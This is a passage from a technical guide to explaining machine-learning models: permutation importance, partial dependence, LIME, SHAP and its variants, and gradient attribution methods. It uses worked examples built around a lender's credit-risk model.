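**Number of features.** The default maximum for tabular data is 10. By default, the package selects features one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer, and otherwise keeps those with the largest weights. Asking for seven instead of six can therefore replace some of the original features as well as add one. If there aren't many columns, the lender could avoid this by turning selection off and reading all the coefficients. The package also returns an R² score for how well the linear model fits the weighted samples, which is worth checking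 before reading any coefficient.

### Inputs that could not occur

All three methods can create records of people who could not exist. If the lender shuffles the column for years with the current employer, a 22-year-old may end up with 30 years of service. Partial dependence creates the same impossible record when it sets everyone's service to 30 years. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model with features for sex and pregnancy, where shuffling produces records of pregnant men.

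The model was not trained on data like this, so its outputs for such people are extrapolations, which can distort the explanation. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depended only on one feature, *x*₁, and added a second feature, *x*₂, that had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. They trained random forests on 200 points, almost none of which combined a high *x*₁ with a low *x*₂. For such combinations, some trees used averages from the high end of the data and others from the low end. Changing *x*₂ therefore changed the predictions, and permutation importance attributed importance to *x*₂ even though it had no effect on the outcome.

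In a larger simulation with ten features, Hooker and Mentch gave five of them the same true effect and correlated two of the five. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature whose true effect was 20% larger. Linear models ranked the features correctly. Hooker and Mentch conclude that the problem comes from combining correlated features with a flexible model.

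The errors can be very large. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a regression with interactions between pairs of features to the Boston house-price data. With ordinary shuffling, the importance of ZN, a measure of land zoned for large plots, was an increase in squared error of about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84. When they restricted the shuffling to realistic values, the importance fell to 0.72. Their random forest was much less affected, probably because a forest averages prices from its training data and so can't predict outside their range.

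Correlation can also make importance scores too low. If two features carry the same information, the model can still get it from one when the analyst shuffles the other. In a breast-cancer example from scikit-learn, this makes every feature look unimportant.

LIME has the same weakness in its default form for tables, although Hooker and Mentch list it among the methods that avoid extrapolation by staying close to the data. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the package samples each feature independently over its whole range, so the samples don't reflect correlations in the training data. If each occupation has its own column of ones and zeros, LIME can produce people with two occupations or none. Patel avoided this by storing occupation in one column and declaring it categorical.

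### Remedies for correlated features

A quick first check is to count the shuffled rows that break a known rule, for example by listing a job that began before the applicant was born. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for whether extrapolation has inflated importance scores.

One remedy is to shuffle values only between similar people, for example by swapping years of service within narrow age bands. Borgonovo and colleagues use a more general version. They transform each feature so its values follow a bell curve, predict it from the other features, shuffle only the prediction errors and convert the results back to the original scale. The new values stay within the feature's original range, and under certain assumptions about the correlations they follow the same distribution as the real data.

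Restricted shuffling also changes what the importance score measures, because it counts only the information that the other features don't already provide. In a test by Borgonovo and colleagues with a known linear formula, raising the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.9 cut each one's true restricted importance from 0.167 to 0.033, although the formula was the same. The score would therefore be a poor guide to whether the lender's model uses postcode, since postcode could score low even if the model relied heavily on it, provided other columns contained much the same information.

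Another option is to remove a feature, retrain the model and measure the loss of performance. This suits a lender deciding whether to stop paying for a credit-bureau file, but it requires a new model for each feature and describes those models rather than the original. For strongly correlated features, the most reliable check Hooker and Mentch know of is to remove or shuffle them together and then retrain. The scikit-learn documentation suggests grouping correlated features and keeping only one from each group.

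The usual replacement for partial dependence is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, which Apley (2016) introduced in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. For years of service, the analyst divides the scale into short intervals, such as 2 to 4 years. For each person in an interval, the analyst predicts the risk at both ends and takes the difference, then averages these differences within the interval. Adding up the averages from left to right gives the curve. Each person's years of service change only within their own interval, so the analyst never predicts the risk for a 22-year-old with 30 years of service. ALE plots are also averages, so they can still hide opposite effects in subgroups.

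### Choosing a method

Permutation importance is the right choice for finding which features a model's overall performance depends on, if the analyst has labels and treats correlated features as a group. With 2,000 test applicants, ten features and 30 shuffles, it needs about 600,000 predictions, which most tabular models can make quickly.

Partial dependence is better for checking whether a model's behaviour agrees with expert knowledge. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* (Rai, He and colleagues, 2025) used it to examine how predicted lung-cancer risk varied with age and smoking. Partial dependence plots should include ICE lines whenever subgroups may differ, and an ALE plot is safer if the feature is strongly correlated with others.

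LIME is the only one of the three designed to explain a single decision. It is most useful for text and images, where deleting a word or hiding a patch is easy to understand, and for finding odd patterns that the analyst can then test directly. For tables, its results depend so much on bins and width that the lender shouldn't use one default run to tell an applicant why it refused a loan.

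## Shapley values and the SHAP library

Unlike LIME's coefficients, SHAP values add up by design and don't depend on bins or a kernel width. They apply a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. To use the rule on a model, an analyst still has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent, which people to compare the case with, and which scale to measure the output on. Each decision can change the scores.

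### The formula and a worked case

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the rule using the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the average increase in profit when that person joins a group of colleagues, taken over all possible groups. For a model, the features are the employees and the output is the profit.

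The calculation needs a value function, *v*(*S*), which gives the payoff for any group *S* of features. In SHAP, *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output given only the features in *S*. With no features it equals the base value, and with all of them it equals the prediction. The Shapley value of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × ( *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) )

The sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*. The number of features is *d*, and |*S*| is the size of the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in *v* when feature *i* is added, if the features are added in random order.

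Suppose the lender's model uses only income and debt. For one applicant, *v*(none) = 0.06, *v*(income) = 0.10, *v*(debt) = 0.20 and *v*(both) = 0.30. Two features can arrive in two orders:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Debt, then income | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The two scores sum to 0.24, which is the prediction of 0.30 minus the base value of 0.06. Income alone would add 0.04 and debt alone would add 0.14, for a total of 0.18. The remaining 0.06 arises only when the model has both features, and the rule splits it equally between them.

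### What the axioms guarantee

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies a short list of conditions, or axioms. *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives four:

- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any group gets a score of zero.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every group get equal scores.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to the total payoff. For a model, this is the completeness property.
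- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. The scores for a random forest are therefore the average of the scores for its trees.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), using a slightly different list of conditions. The most distinctive is consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every group as it did before. They proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values satisfy the whole list. LIME's usual settings violate consistency, completeness or both.

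These guarantees apply to *v*, but the theorem doesn't determine how to get *v* from a model. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists several methods researchers have used. These methods give very different scores, so the paper calls the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a reason to trust any one of them.

### Filling in the absent features

A model normally needs a value for every feature, so to calculate *v*(income), the analyst has to replace the applicant's debt with other people's debts and average the predictions. The marginal version draws these debts from all the background applicants, whatever their incomes. The conditional version draws them only from people whose incomes are the same as or similar to the applicant's. The shap library calls the marginal version "interventional", and some papers call the conditional version "observational".

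The two versions agree if the features are independent. The difference is clearest when one feature copies another. Let the model be *f* = *x*₁, and let *x*₂ always equal *x*₁ in the data, with both having a mean of zero:

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| *v*(none) | 0 | 0 |
| *v*(*x*₁) | *x*₁ | *x*₁ |
| *v*(*x*₂) | 0 | *x*₁ |
| *v*(both) | *x*₁ | *x*₁ |
| Score for *x*₁ | *x*₁ | *x*₁/2 |
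| Score for *x*₂ | 0 | *x*₁/2 |

The model never uses *x*₂, so the marginal version gives it no credit. The conditional version gives it half the credit, because anyone who knows *x*₂ can predict the output perfectly. A weaker correlation shifts less credit. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) study the model *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ when all three features equal 1. If the features have means of 0 and variances of 1, and *x*₂ and *x*₃ have a correlation of 0.8, the conditional scores for *x*₂ and *x*₃ are 2.4 and 2.6, while the marginal scores are 2 and 3.

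Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version. Since it is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal one by assuming that the features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is the right definition. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number entered into the program. A change in real income might affect the applicant's debts, but changing the number doesn't change the other inputs. They conclude that an explanation of the program should fix some inputs and average over the usual values of the rest, as the marginal version does.

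Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version also gave scores to the other seven. They warn that such scores could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that a model uses a feature it ignores. Sparse data creates another problem. If nobody else in the records shares any of an applicant's exact values, knowing any one feature identifies the applicant, and all the features get equal scores. With ten features and a gap of 0.24 to explain, each would get 0.024. Averaging over people with similar values helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear rule for how similar they should be. This second problem comes from estimating the conditional version on limited data, so it is a weaker objection to the definition itself.

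Some prefer the conditional version because the marginal one, like permutation importance, can create records of people who could not exist. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. However, they treat the conditional values as correct, so someone who accepts Janzing and colleagues' definition would not call the marginal scores wrong just because they differ from the conditional ones.

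Chen and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the purpose, because the marginal version is "true to the model" and the conditional version is "true to the data". They trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub website, ranked each applicant's features by each version's scores, and set up to ten features to their means in rank order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was close to inevitable, because in a linear model with weights β, a feature's marginal score is β(*x* − mean), which is exactly how much the output falls when the feature moves to its mean.

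For the other purpose, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated set and drop the others. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes that lasso had dropped. But the marginal ranking did about as well when they replaced lasso with elastic net, a regression method that shares weight among correlated features. Fitting elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

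A lender that wants to explain why its model refused an applicant therefore has good reason to use marginal values. Conditional values could instead help the lender check whether the model's output carries information about a characteristic that was left out. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict five-year mortality without using body mass index, and conditional values still gave that feature credit through waist circumference and other correlated features. They note that a simple correlation analysis can also reveal such proxies.

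A third option uses knowledge of which features cause which. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that, for two correlated features, the causal values equal the marginal ones if a hidden common cause explains the correlation, and the conditional ones if the features affect each other in a cycle. Few lenders could draw a reliable diagram of all the causes linking their columns.

Conditional values also usually need separate software, because computing them requires estimating how the absent features depend on the known ones for every group. Assuming bell-shaped distributions makes this fast but can introduce large errors. More flexible approaches train an extra model, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses pre-trained models for tables. According to its change log (Norsk Regnesentral, 2026), the Norwegian Computing Center's shapr package for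 R has had a Python interface on PyPI since August 2025, and this interface can now pass its results to shap's charts.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways of filling in absent features on credit, fraud and other risk data. None was best on all of the paper's numerical measures, so a report of SHAP values should name the one used.

### Cost and sampling

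With *d* features there are 2ᵈ groups. The lender could evaluate all 1,024 groups for ten features, but twenty features form more than a million. Each group needs a prediction for every background row, so with 100 rows, explaining one applicant would take about 100,000 predictions for ten features and 100 million for twenty.

Permutation sampling evaluates only some of the orderings. The program starts with a background row, replaces its values with the applicant's one at a time in a random order, and records each change in the model's output. It repeats this with other orders and background rows, then averages the changes for each feature. The scores are right on average but vary with the random draws. They always add up correctly, because the changes along each ordering sum to the full difference between the background row's output and the applicant's. Running each ordering backwards as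 well reduces the random error. If a model's interactions involve only pairs of features, as in the two-feature example above, one ordering and its reverse give the exact answer for a given background row, because each feature in a pair is replaced after the other in one of the two orderings.

KernelSHAP gets the scores from a regression instead. Like LIME, it represents each group with ones for present features and zeros for absent ones, and fits a linear model to the outputs. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the coefficients equal the Shapley values:

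weight(*S*) = (*d* − 1) / ( *C* × |*S*| × (*d* − |*S*|) )

*C* is the number of groups of the same size as *S*. With ten features, a group of one has a weight of 0.1 and a group of five has a weight of about 0.0014, so very small and very large groups count most. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty group and the full group, so the software forces the regression to match the base value and the prediction exactly.

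The lender's two-feature case shows that this works. The two scores must sum to 0.24, and the groups with one feature have equal weights. If income's score is *a*, debt's is 0.24 − *a*, and the regression minimises:

(0.04 − *a*)² + (0.14 − (0.24 − *a*))² = (0.04 − *a*)² + (0.10 − *a*)²

The minimum is halfway between 0.04 and 0.10, so *a* = 0.07, the same as before.

KernelSHAP calculates exact Shapley values if it evaluates every group of features, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, but the meaning of those values still depends on the value function, which is normally the marginal one. According to the documentation for RAPIDS, a set of data-science libraries for graphics processors, shap's automatic setting allows 2,048 evaluations plus two for each feature. That is enough to evaluate every group when there are ten features, but only about 0.2% of the groups when there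 are twenty. The R package *kernelshap* calculates exact values by default for up to eight features and combines exact calculation with sampling above that.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues tested several sampling methods on boosted trees, for which they could calculate exact Shapley values. A version of KernelSHAP that evaluates each group of features along with its complement (the features left out of the group) was the most accurate on datasets with 10 and 79 features. Methods that explain one feature at a time did better on a dataset with 280 features, probably because they used more samples for the features whose contributions varied most.

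### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees. If a tree is five levels deep, at most five features determine whether an applicant reaches a particular leaf (end point). The algorithm moves down the tree and tracks the proportion of all groups of features that would reach each leaf, so it doesn't have to list them. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) gives the running time as proportional to *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the largest number of leaves in a tree and *D* the depth. With 100 trees, 32 leaves and a depth of 5, this is about 80,000 steps per applicant, however many features the lender has.

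TreeSHAP has two versions. Interventional TreeSHAP calculates exact marginal values for the background rows the user supplies, and its running time is proportional to the number of rows. Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background rows. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. Chen and colleagues classify it as a biased estimate of conditional values.

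A small tree shows where the bias comes from. Suppose it first splits the lender's applicants by debt and predicts a default risk of 1% for the 6,000 with low debt, 2,000 of whom have low incomes. It then splits the 4,000 with high debt by income, predicting a risk of 15% for the 3,000 with low incomes and 9% for the other 1,000. The average prediction is 6%, and the prediction for an applicant with low income and high debt is 15%.

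| Version | *v*(low income) | *v*(high debt) | Income's score | Debt's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.066 | 0.120 | 0.018 | 0.072 |
| Conditional | 0.094 | 0.135 | 0.025 | 0.066 |
| Path-dependent | 0.066 | 0.135 | 0.011 | 0.080 |

All three rows add up to 0.09, apart from rounding. When debt is absent, the path-dependent version matches the marginal calculation. It gives the high-debt branch a weight of 40%, its share of all applicants, although 60% of people with low incomes have high debt. When income is absent, it matches the conditional calculation because it uses the mix of incomes within the high-debt branch. Its score for income is lower than both the marginal and conditional scores. A commenter on GitHub explains that, in general, the algorithm's weights aren't true conditional probabilities because it doesn't account for how known features lower in the tree change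 the probability of the branches above them.

| Method | Models | Version | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula, β(*x* − mean) | Linear | Marginal | Yes |
| Permutation sampling | Any | Usually marginal | Right on average, with random error |
| KernelSHAP | Any | Usually marginal | Only if it evaluates every group |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Trees | Marginal | Yes |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Trees | Rough conditional | No random error, but biased |

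"Exact" here means exact for the chosen background rows, which are usually themselves a sample.

According to SHAP's documentation, since version 0.47 the library has defaulted to interventional TreeSHAP if the user supplies background data and to the path-dependent version otherwise. Two analysts at the lender could therefore explain the same model with the same command and get different scores because only one of them supplied background data. The library also has an `approximate` option that uses a single ordering of the features. It is faster, but it loses the consistency guarantee and gives too much weight to splits low in the tree.

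### Background data

Changing the background data can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a linear model adds 1 percentage point of risk for each £1,000 of debt, and an applicant owes £8,000. If the background data is all applicants, who owe £5,000 on average, the score for debt is +3 points. If it is only self-employed applicants, who owe £9,000 on average, the score is −1 point. Both scores are correct, but they compare the applicant with different groups. The mix of defaulters and repayers in the background data also affects the scores (see "How class imbalance changes explanations").

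A single reference row is faster but harder to justify. In an example from Chen and colleagues, where the reference row is all zeros, a man's sex gets a score of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although both versions of the model make the same predictions. For large datasets, SHAP's documentation suggests either a single reference or a summary made with k-means, which groups similar rows and represents each group by its average. An average row may describe someone who couldn't exist, such as a person with 0.4 mortgages.

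According to SHAP's documentation, the library's standard tool for filling in absent features uses at most 100 rows by default and draws a random sample from any larger dataset. If the lender passes in all 10,000 applicants, the library compares predictions against only 100 of them, including about six defaulters. If the model's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.10, the base value has a standard error of 0.01, so it could easily be 0.05 or 0.07 instead of 0.06. With 1,000 rows, the standard error falls to about 0.003.

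Rerunning the analysis won't reveal this error, because SHAP's sampling function uses the same random seed by default and so draws the same 100 people each time. To detect it, the analyst can compare the reported base value with the model's average output over all 10,000 applicants, or repeat the analysis with different samples.

Version 0.52.0, from May 2026, began logging a message when the library reduces the background data. CloseChoice (2024), one of shap's maintainers, proposed the code change in *improve transparency concerning background samples* and originally used a warning. A reviewer objected that the library takes a sample in most runs, so a visible warning would annoy people. The released version logs the message at the "INFO" level, which Python hides unless the user changes the logging settings.

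To keep more rows, users can pass `shap.maskers.Independent(X, max_samples=1000)` in place of the plain dataset. In the same discussion, one user reported that TreeExplainer, the library's tool for tree models, still cut the data to 100 rows whatever they tried. CloseChoice replied that this shouldn't happen and asked for an example. It is safest to count the rows in the explainer's `data` attribute before using the results.

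### Probabilities or log-odds

SHAP values are in the units of the output being explained, and the default output differs between models. According to SHAP's documentation, TreeExplainer uses log-odds for XGBoost, a popular package for boosted trees, and probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests. A score of 0.5 would be a much larger effect in probability than in log-odds. To compare the two models, the lender should first put both on the same scale. TreeExplainer can explain XGBoost's probabilities, but only with the interventional version and a background dataset.

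Features' effects are often simpler in log-odds. In the two-feature case, income raises the probability by 0.04 if it is added first and by 0.10 if it is added after debt. Converting the four values of *v* to log-odds gives −2.75, −2.20, −1.39 and −0.85. Income then raises the log-odds by about 0.55 if it is added first and 0.54 if it is added second, so the apparent interaction almost disappears. The log-odds scores are 0.55 for income and 1.36 for debt.

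KernelSHAP's "logit" option averages the probabilities first and then converts the average to log-odds. TreeExplainer's default for XGBoost averages the log-odds, which produces a different base value. If half the applicants have a predicted risk of 1% and half have 11%, the average probability is 6%, but the average of their log-odds corresponds to only 3.4%. A lender that converts TreeExplainer's base value back to a probability may therefore find that it doesn't match the model's average risk, even though nothing has gone wrong.

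The library can check that the scores and the base value add up to the model's output. This catches some software errors, but in TreeExplainer the check currently runs only on the model's raw output. The check also can't detect a poor choice of background data or value function, since all three versions in the small tree add up.

### Average scores as global importance

The library's bar chart ranks features by their average absolute score, because positive and negative scores would offset each other in a signed average. In a model that adds up its features' effects, every feature's signed average would be zero if the analyst used the same people as both the cases to explain and the background data.

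Ranking features by the average size of their scores favours those that affect many people slightly over those that affect a few people strongly. Suppose a recent bankruptcy adds 0.40 to the predicted risk, and 1% of applicants have one. The score for bankruptcy is +0.396 for those applicants and −0.004 for everyone else, so its average size is about 0.008. A feature that moves everyone's prediction up or down by 0.01 would rank higher, although bankruptcy probably decides the outcome for the applicants who have one. Adding each feature's largest score to the chart, or plotting each person's score as a dot, would show these strong but rare effects.

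A feature can also have a high average without improving the model. If the lender's model has memorised random patterns in the application date, the date may have large SHAP values on new applicants even though it makes their predictions worse. Comparing SHAP values with permutation importance on a test set can reveal this, because the date's permutation importance would be near zero or negative. Either ranking can change when the lender retrains the model, which "Checking an explanation for stability and faithfulness" covers.

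### When contributions cancel

A feature can affect a prediction and still get a score of zero. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) point out in *Regional Explanations* that a feature may raise the output when added to some groups of features and lower it when added to others. Suppose another applicant's values are *v*(none) = 0.06, *v*(income) = 0.10, *v*(debt) = 0.20 and *v*(both) = 0.16. Adding income first raises the expected output by 0.04, but adding it after debt lowers it by 0.04, so income's score is zero. Debt gets the full difference of 0.10 between *v*(both) and *v*(none). Someone reading the chart might conclude that income played no part, although without it the expected output would be 0.20 instead of 0.16.

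For tree models, the `shap_interaction_values` function can show this. It separates each score into a main effect and the feature's share of its interactions with every other feature. Here income has a main effect of +0.04 and an interaction with debt of −0.04. The output has a row and a column for each feature, so with 30 features the lender would probably look only at the largest interactions.

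Conversely, a feature can get credit for a prediction that doesn't depend on it. Amoukou and Brunel show this for models that use different formulas for different kinds of case, even when all the features are independent and the calculation is exact. Suppose the lender's model considers savings only for self-employed applicants, who make up 20% of the background data. A salaried applicant has savings that would lower a self-employed person's predicted risk by 0.10, compared with average savings. In half of all orderings, the calculation adds savings before employment type, when it still treats the applicant as having a 20% chance of being self-employed. Savings therefore get a score of ½ × 0.20 × (−0.10) = −0.01.

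Amoukou and Brunel regard this as a basic fault in a local explanation. They propose dividing the cases into regions where the model behaves similarly, then measuring how much worse the predictions in each region become without a feature. A lender that wants to keep using SHAP could compare salaried applicants only with other salaried applicants, which would make the score for savings zero in this example.

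## Gradient methods for neural networks

Sampling Shapley values pixel by pixel is very slow for images. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 inputs, so even changing each input once would take that many runs of the model. Gradient methods score all the inputs together, using the gradient of the network's output with respect to each input. They need access to the model's weights, and they don't suit decision trees, whose output changes in jumps.

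### What a gradient measures

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple functions. A common choice of function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The gradient is the list of the output's slopes, one for each input:

∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ (change in output) / (small change in *x*ᵢ)

If the slope for debt is 0.00002 per pound at an applicant's current values, another £100 of debt would raise the predicted risk by about 0.002. Another £10,000 might not raise it by 0.2, because the slope can change as the debt grows.

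Software calculates the slopes by backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks. It runs the network forwards once, then works back once from the output to the inputs, combining the slopes of successive layers. These two passes are enough for any number of inputs. For an image, the result is a sensitivity map (or saliency map), which colours each pixel by its slope for the chosen class.

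Each slope depends on the units of its input. If the lender recorded debt in thousands of pounds, the slope for debt would be 1,000 times larger. Multiplying each slope by the input's value removes this dependence, and in a linear model without a constant term the products add up to the output.

Neither version handles saturation, where increasing an input further no longer changes the output. For example, *f*(*x*) = min(*x*, 1) rises with *x* until *x* reaches 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2, the gradient and the gradient times the input are both 0, even though changing *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Image classifiers often behave like this. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a 2020 article on Distill, plots a network's output as an image fades in from black. The score for the correct class rises early and then barely changes, so the gradients at the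 finished image are small.

### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps also have bright pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest in *SmoothGrad* that this happens because the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. When they moved between two images that looked identical to a person, the gradient for a single pixel changed considerably along the way.

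Their remedy is to add random noise to the image *n* times, calculate a gradient map for each noisy copy and average the maps:

SmoothGrad(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σₖ ∂*f*(*x* + εₖ)/∂*x*

Each εₖ is a fresh draw of normally distributed noise. Smilkov and colleagues got the best balance of sharpness and structure when the noise had a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. With 50 copies, the method takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. They judged its maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps for 200 random images, but only by eye, because they had no correct maps to compare with.

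Averaging nearby slopes doesn't solve saturation if the flat region is wide. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 would move only about 0.6% of the copies below *x* = 1, so the average slope would be 0.006.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the slopes over the whole route from a baseline *x*′ to the input *x*. It then multiplies each average by the distance that the input has moved:

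IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

The network receives the baseline at α = 0, the real input at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. For example, the function min(*x*, 1) has a slope of 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and a slope of 0 over the second half. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

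The method also divides credit between inputs that work together. Let *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, with an input of (2, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0):

| | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Along the route, the slope for *x*₁ is 3α and the slope for *x*₂ is 2α, so they average 1.5 and 1. Multiplying these averages by the inputs, 2 and 3, gives 3 for each feature, and the sum equals the output of 6. Multiplying the slopes at the end of the route by the inputs instead counts the joint effect twice.

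Shapley values are also 3 and 3 here, but the two methods can disagree. For *f* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, which is the smaller input along the whole route, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness for any baseline, but this doesn't rule out wrong conclusions ("Questions that an attribution cannot answer" covers a theorem about this). Software approximates the integral with a sum over *m* points. The simple sum from Sundararajan and colleagues gives each input in the product example a score of 3.3 at *m* = 10 and 3.03 at *m* = 100. They found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total score within 5% of the change in output, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Users can compare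 the total with the change in output and add points if the gap is large.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, a grid showing how strongly it responded at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, whose filters tend to respond to recognisable parts of objects. The method averages the slopes of the class score *y* over each map *A*ₖ to get a weight, then adds up the weighted maps and removes negative totals:

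*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

heat(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

*Z* is the number of positions in the grid. Suppose two maps have weights of 0.5 and −1. A position where their values are 4 and 1 gets a heat of 2 − 1 = 1. A position where their values are 1 and 2 gets 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which becomes 0. The finished map therefore does not show evidence against the class.

The resulting map is coarse. In the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, it has 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of a standard 224-by-224 image. The map can separate a cat from a dog in the same photograph, but it can't show which stripes mattered. To add detail, they multiply it by a map from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass. On its own, guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog".

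In a test of locating objects in images, Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for plain gradients. Both figures include the 30.4% of images that the network misclassified. A network may also use the background, so locating the object doesn't necessarily explain the prediction. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' examples, a network predicted "cabbage butterfly" based partly on the leaf.

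| Method | Cost of one explanation | Complete? | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | One forward and one backward pass | No | Sign or absolute value |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 gradients | No | Noise, number of copies |
| Integrated Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradients | Yes, apart from numerical error | Baseline, number of points |
| Grad-CAM | One forward and part of a backward pass | No | Layer |

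Display choices affect the maps too. Smilkov and colleagues cap the brightest values at the 99th percentile because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map nearly black. They also warn that multiplying slopes by the image can add edges that come from the photograph rather than the network. Randomisation tests can help detect such maps (see "Checking an explanation for stability and faithfulness").

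### Choosing a baseline

The usual baseline for images is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues chose it because it contains no objects and gives a class score near zero. But the formula multiplies by *x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′, so any pixel that is already black scores exactly zero, even if it matters to the prediction. If the lender had a network that checked photographs of payslips for forgery, the black printed figures would get no credit, and all of it would go to the paper around them. The Distill article shows the same problem with a photograph of a killer whale, whose black parts receive no credit.

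Tabular data has the same problem. In the article's example, a medical model uses a baseline of zero for every feature, so a patient with a blood sugar level of 0 would get a score of 0 for blood sugar, although such a level would be fatal.

Each alternative has a weakness of its own:

- **Average image.** For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this is a uniform grey, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out. Pixels of that grey then score zero.
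- **Blurred image.** This removes detail but keeps large areas of colour. The middle of a big dark patch stays dark after blurring, so it still gets little credit, while edges and textures get more.
- **Random noise.** Some pixels will match the baseline by chance, so the user needs to average over many noise images.
- **Most distant image.** Setting every colour value to the valid extreme furthest from the original avoids zero scores, but the baseline then contains a lot of information about the original.

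The choice of baseline can affect results as much as the choice of method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on 500 ImageNet images using DiffID, a faithfulness score for which higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline image, 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred one. The spectral method follows a different path from baseline to input, and its scores varied only from 0.314 to 0.345.

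Another option, expected gradients, draws many baselines from real data and averages the results. The scores add up to the prediction minus the base value, as SHAP values do. However, the blends along each route can still be unrealistic. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports that in medical imaging, the route from one patient's scan to another's passes through anatomically implausible images. It argues for a counterfactual baseline, a realistic scan close to the patient's own but without signs of the disease. A hospital would usually need another model to generate such a scan, and that model's errors could affect the explanation.

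### Applying the methods to language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers called an embedding for each one. A word like "lawyer" can't be increased by 1%, so gradient methods calculate slopes for the numbers in the embedding and add up each token's results.

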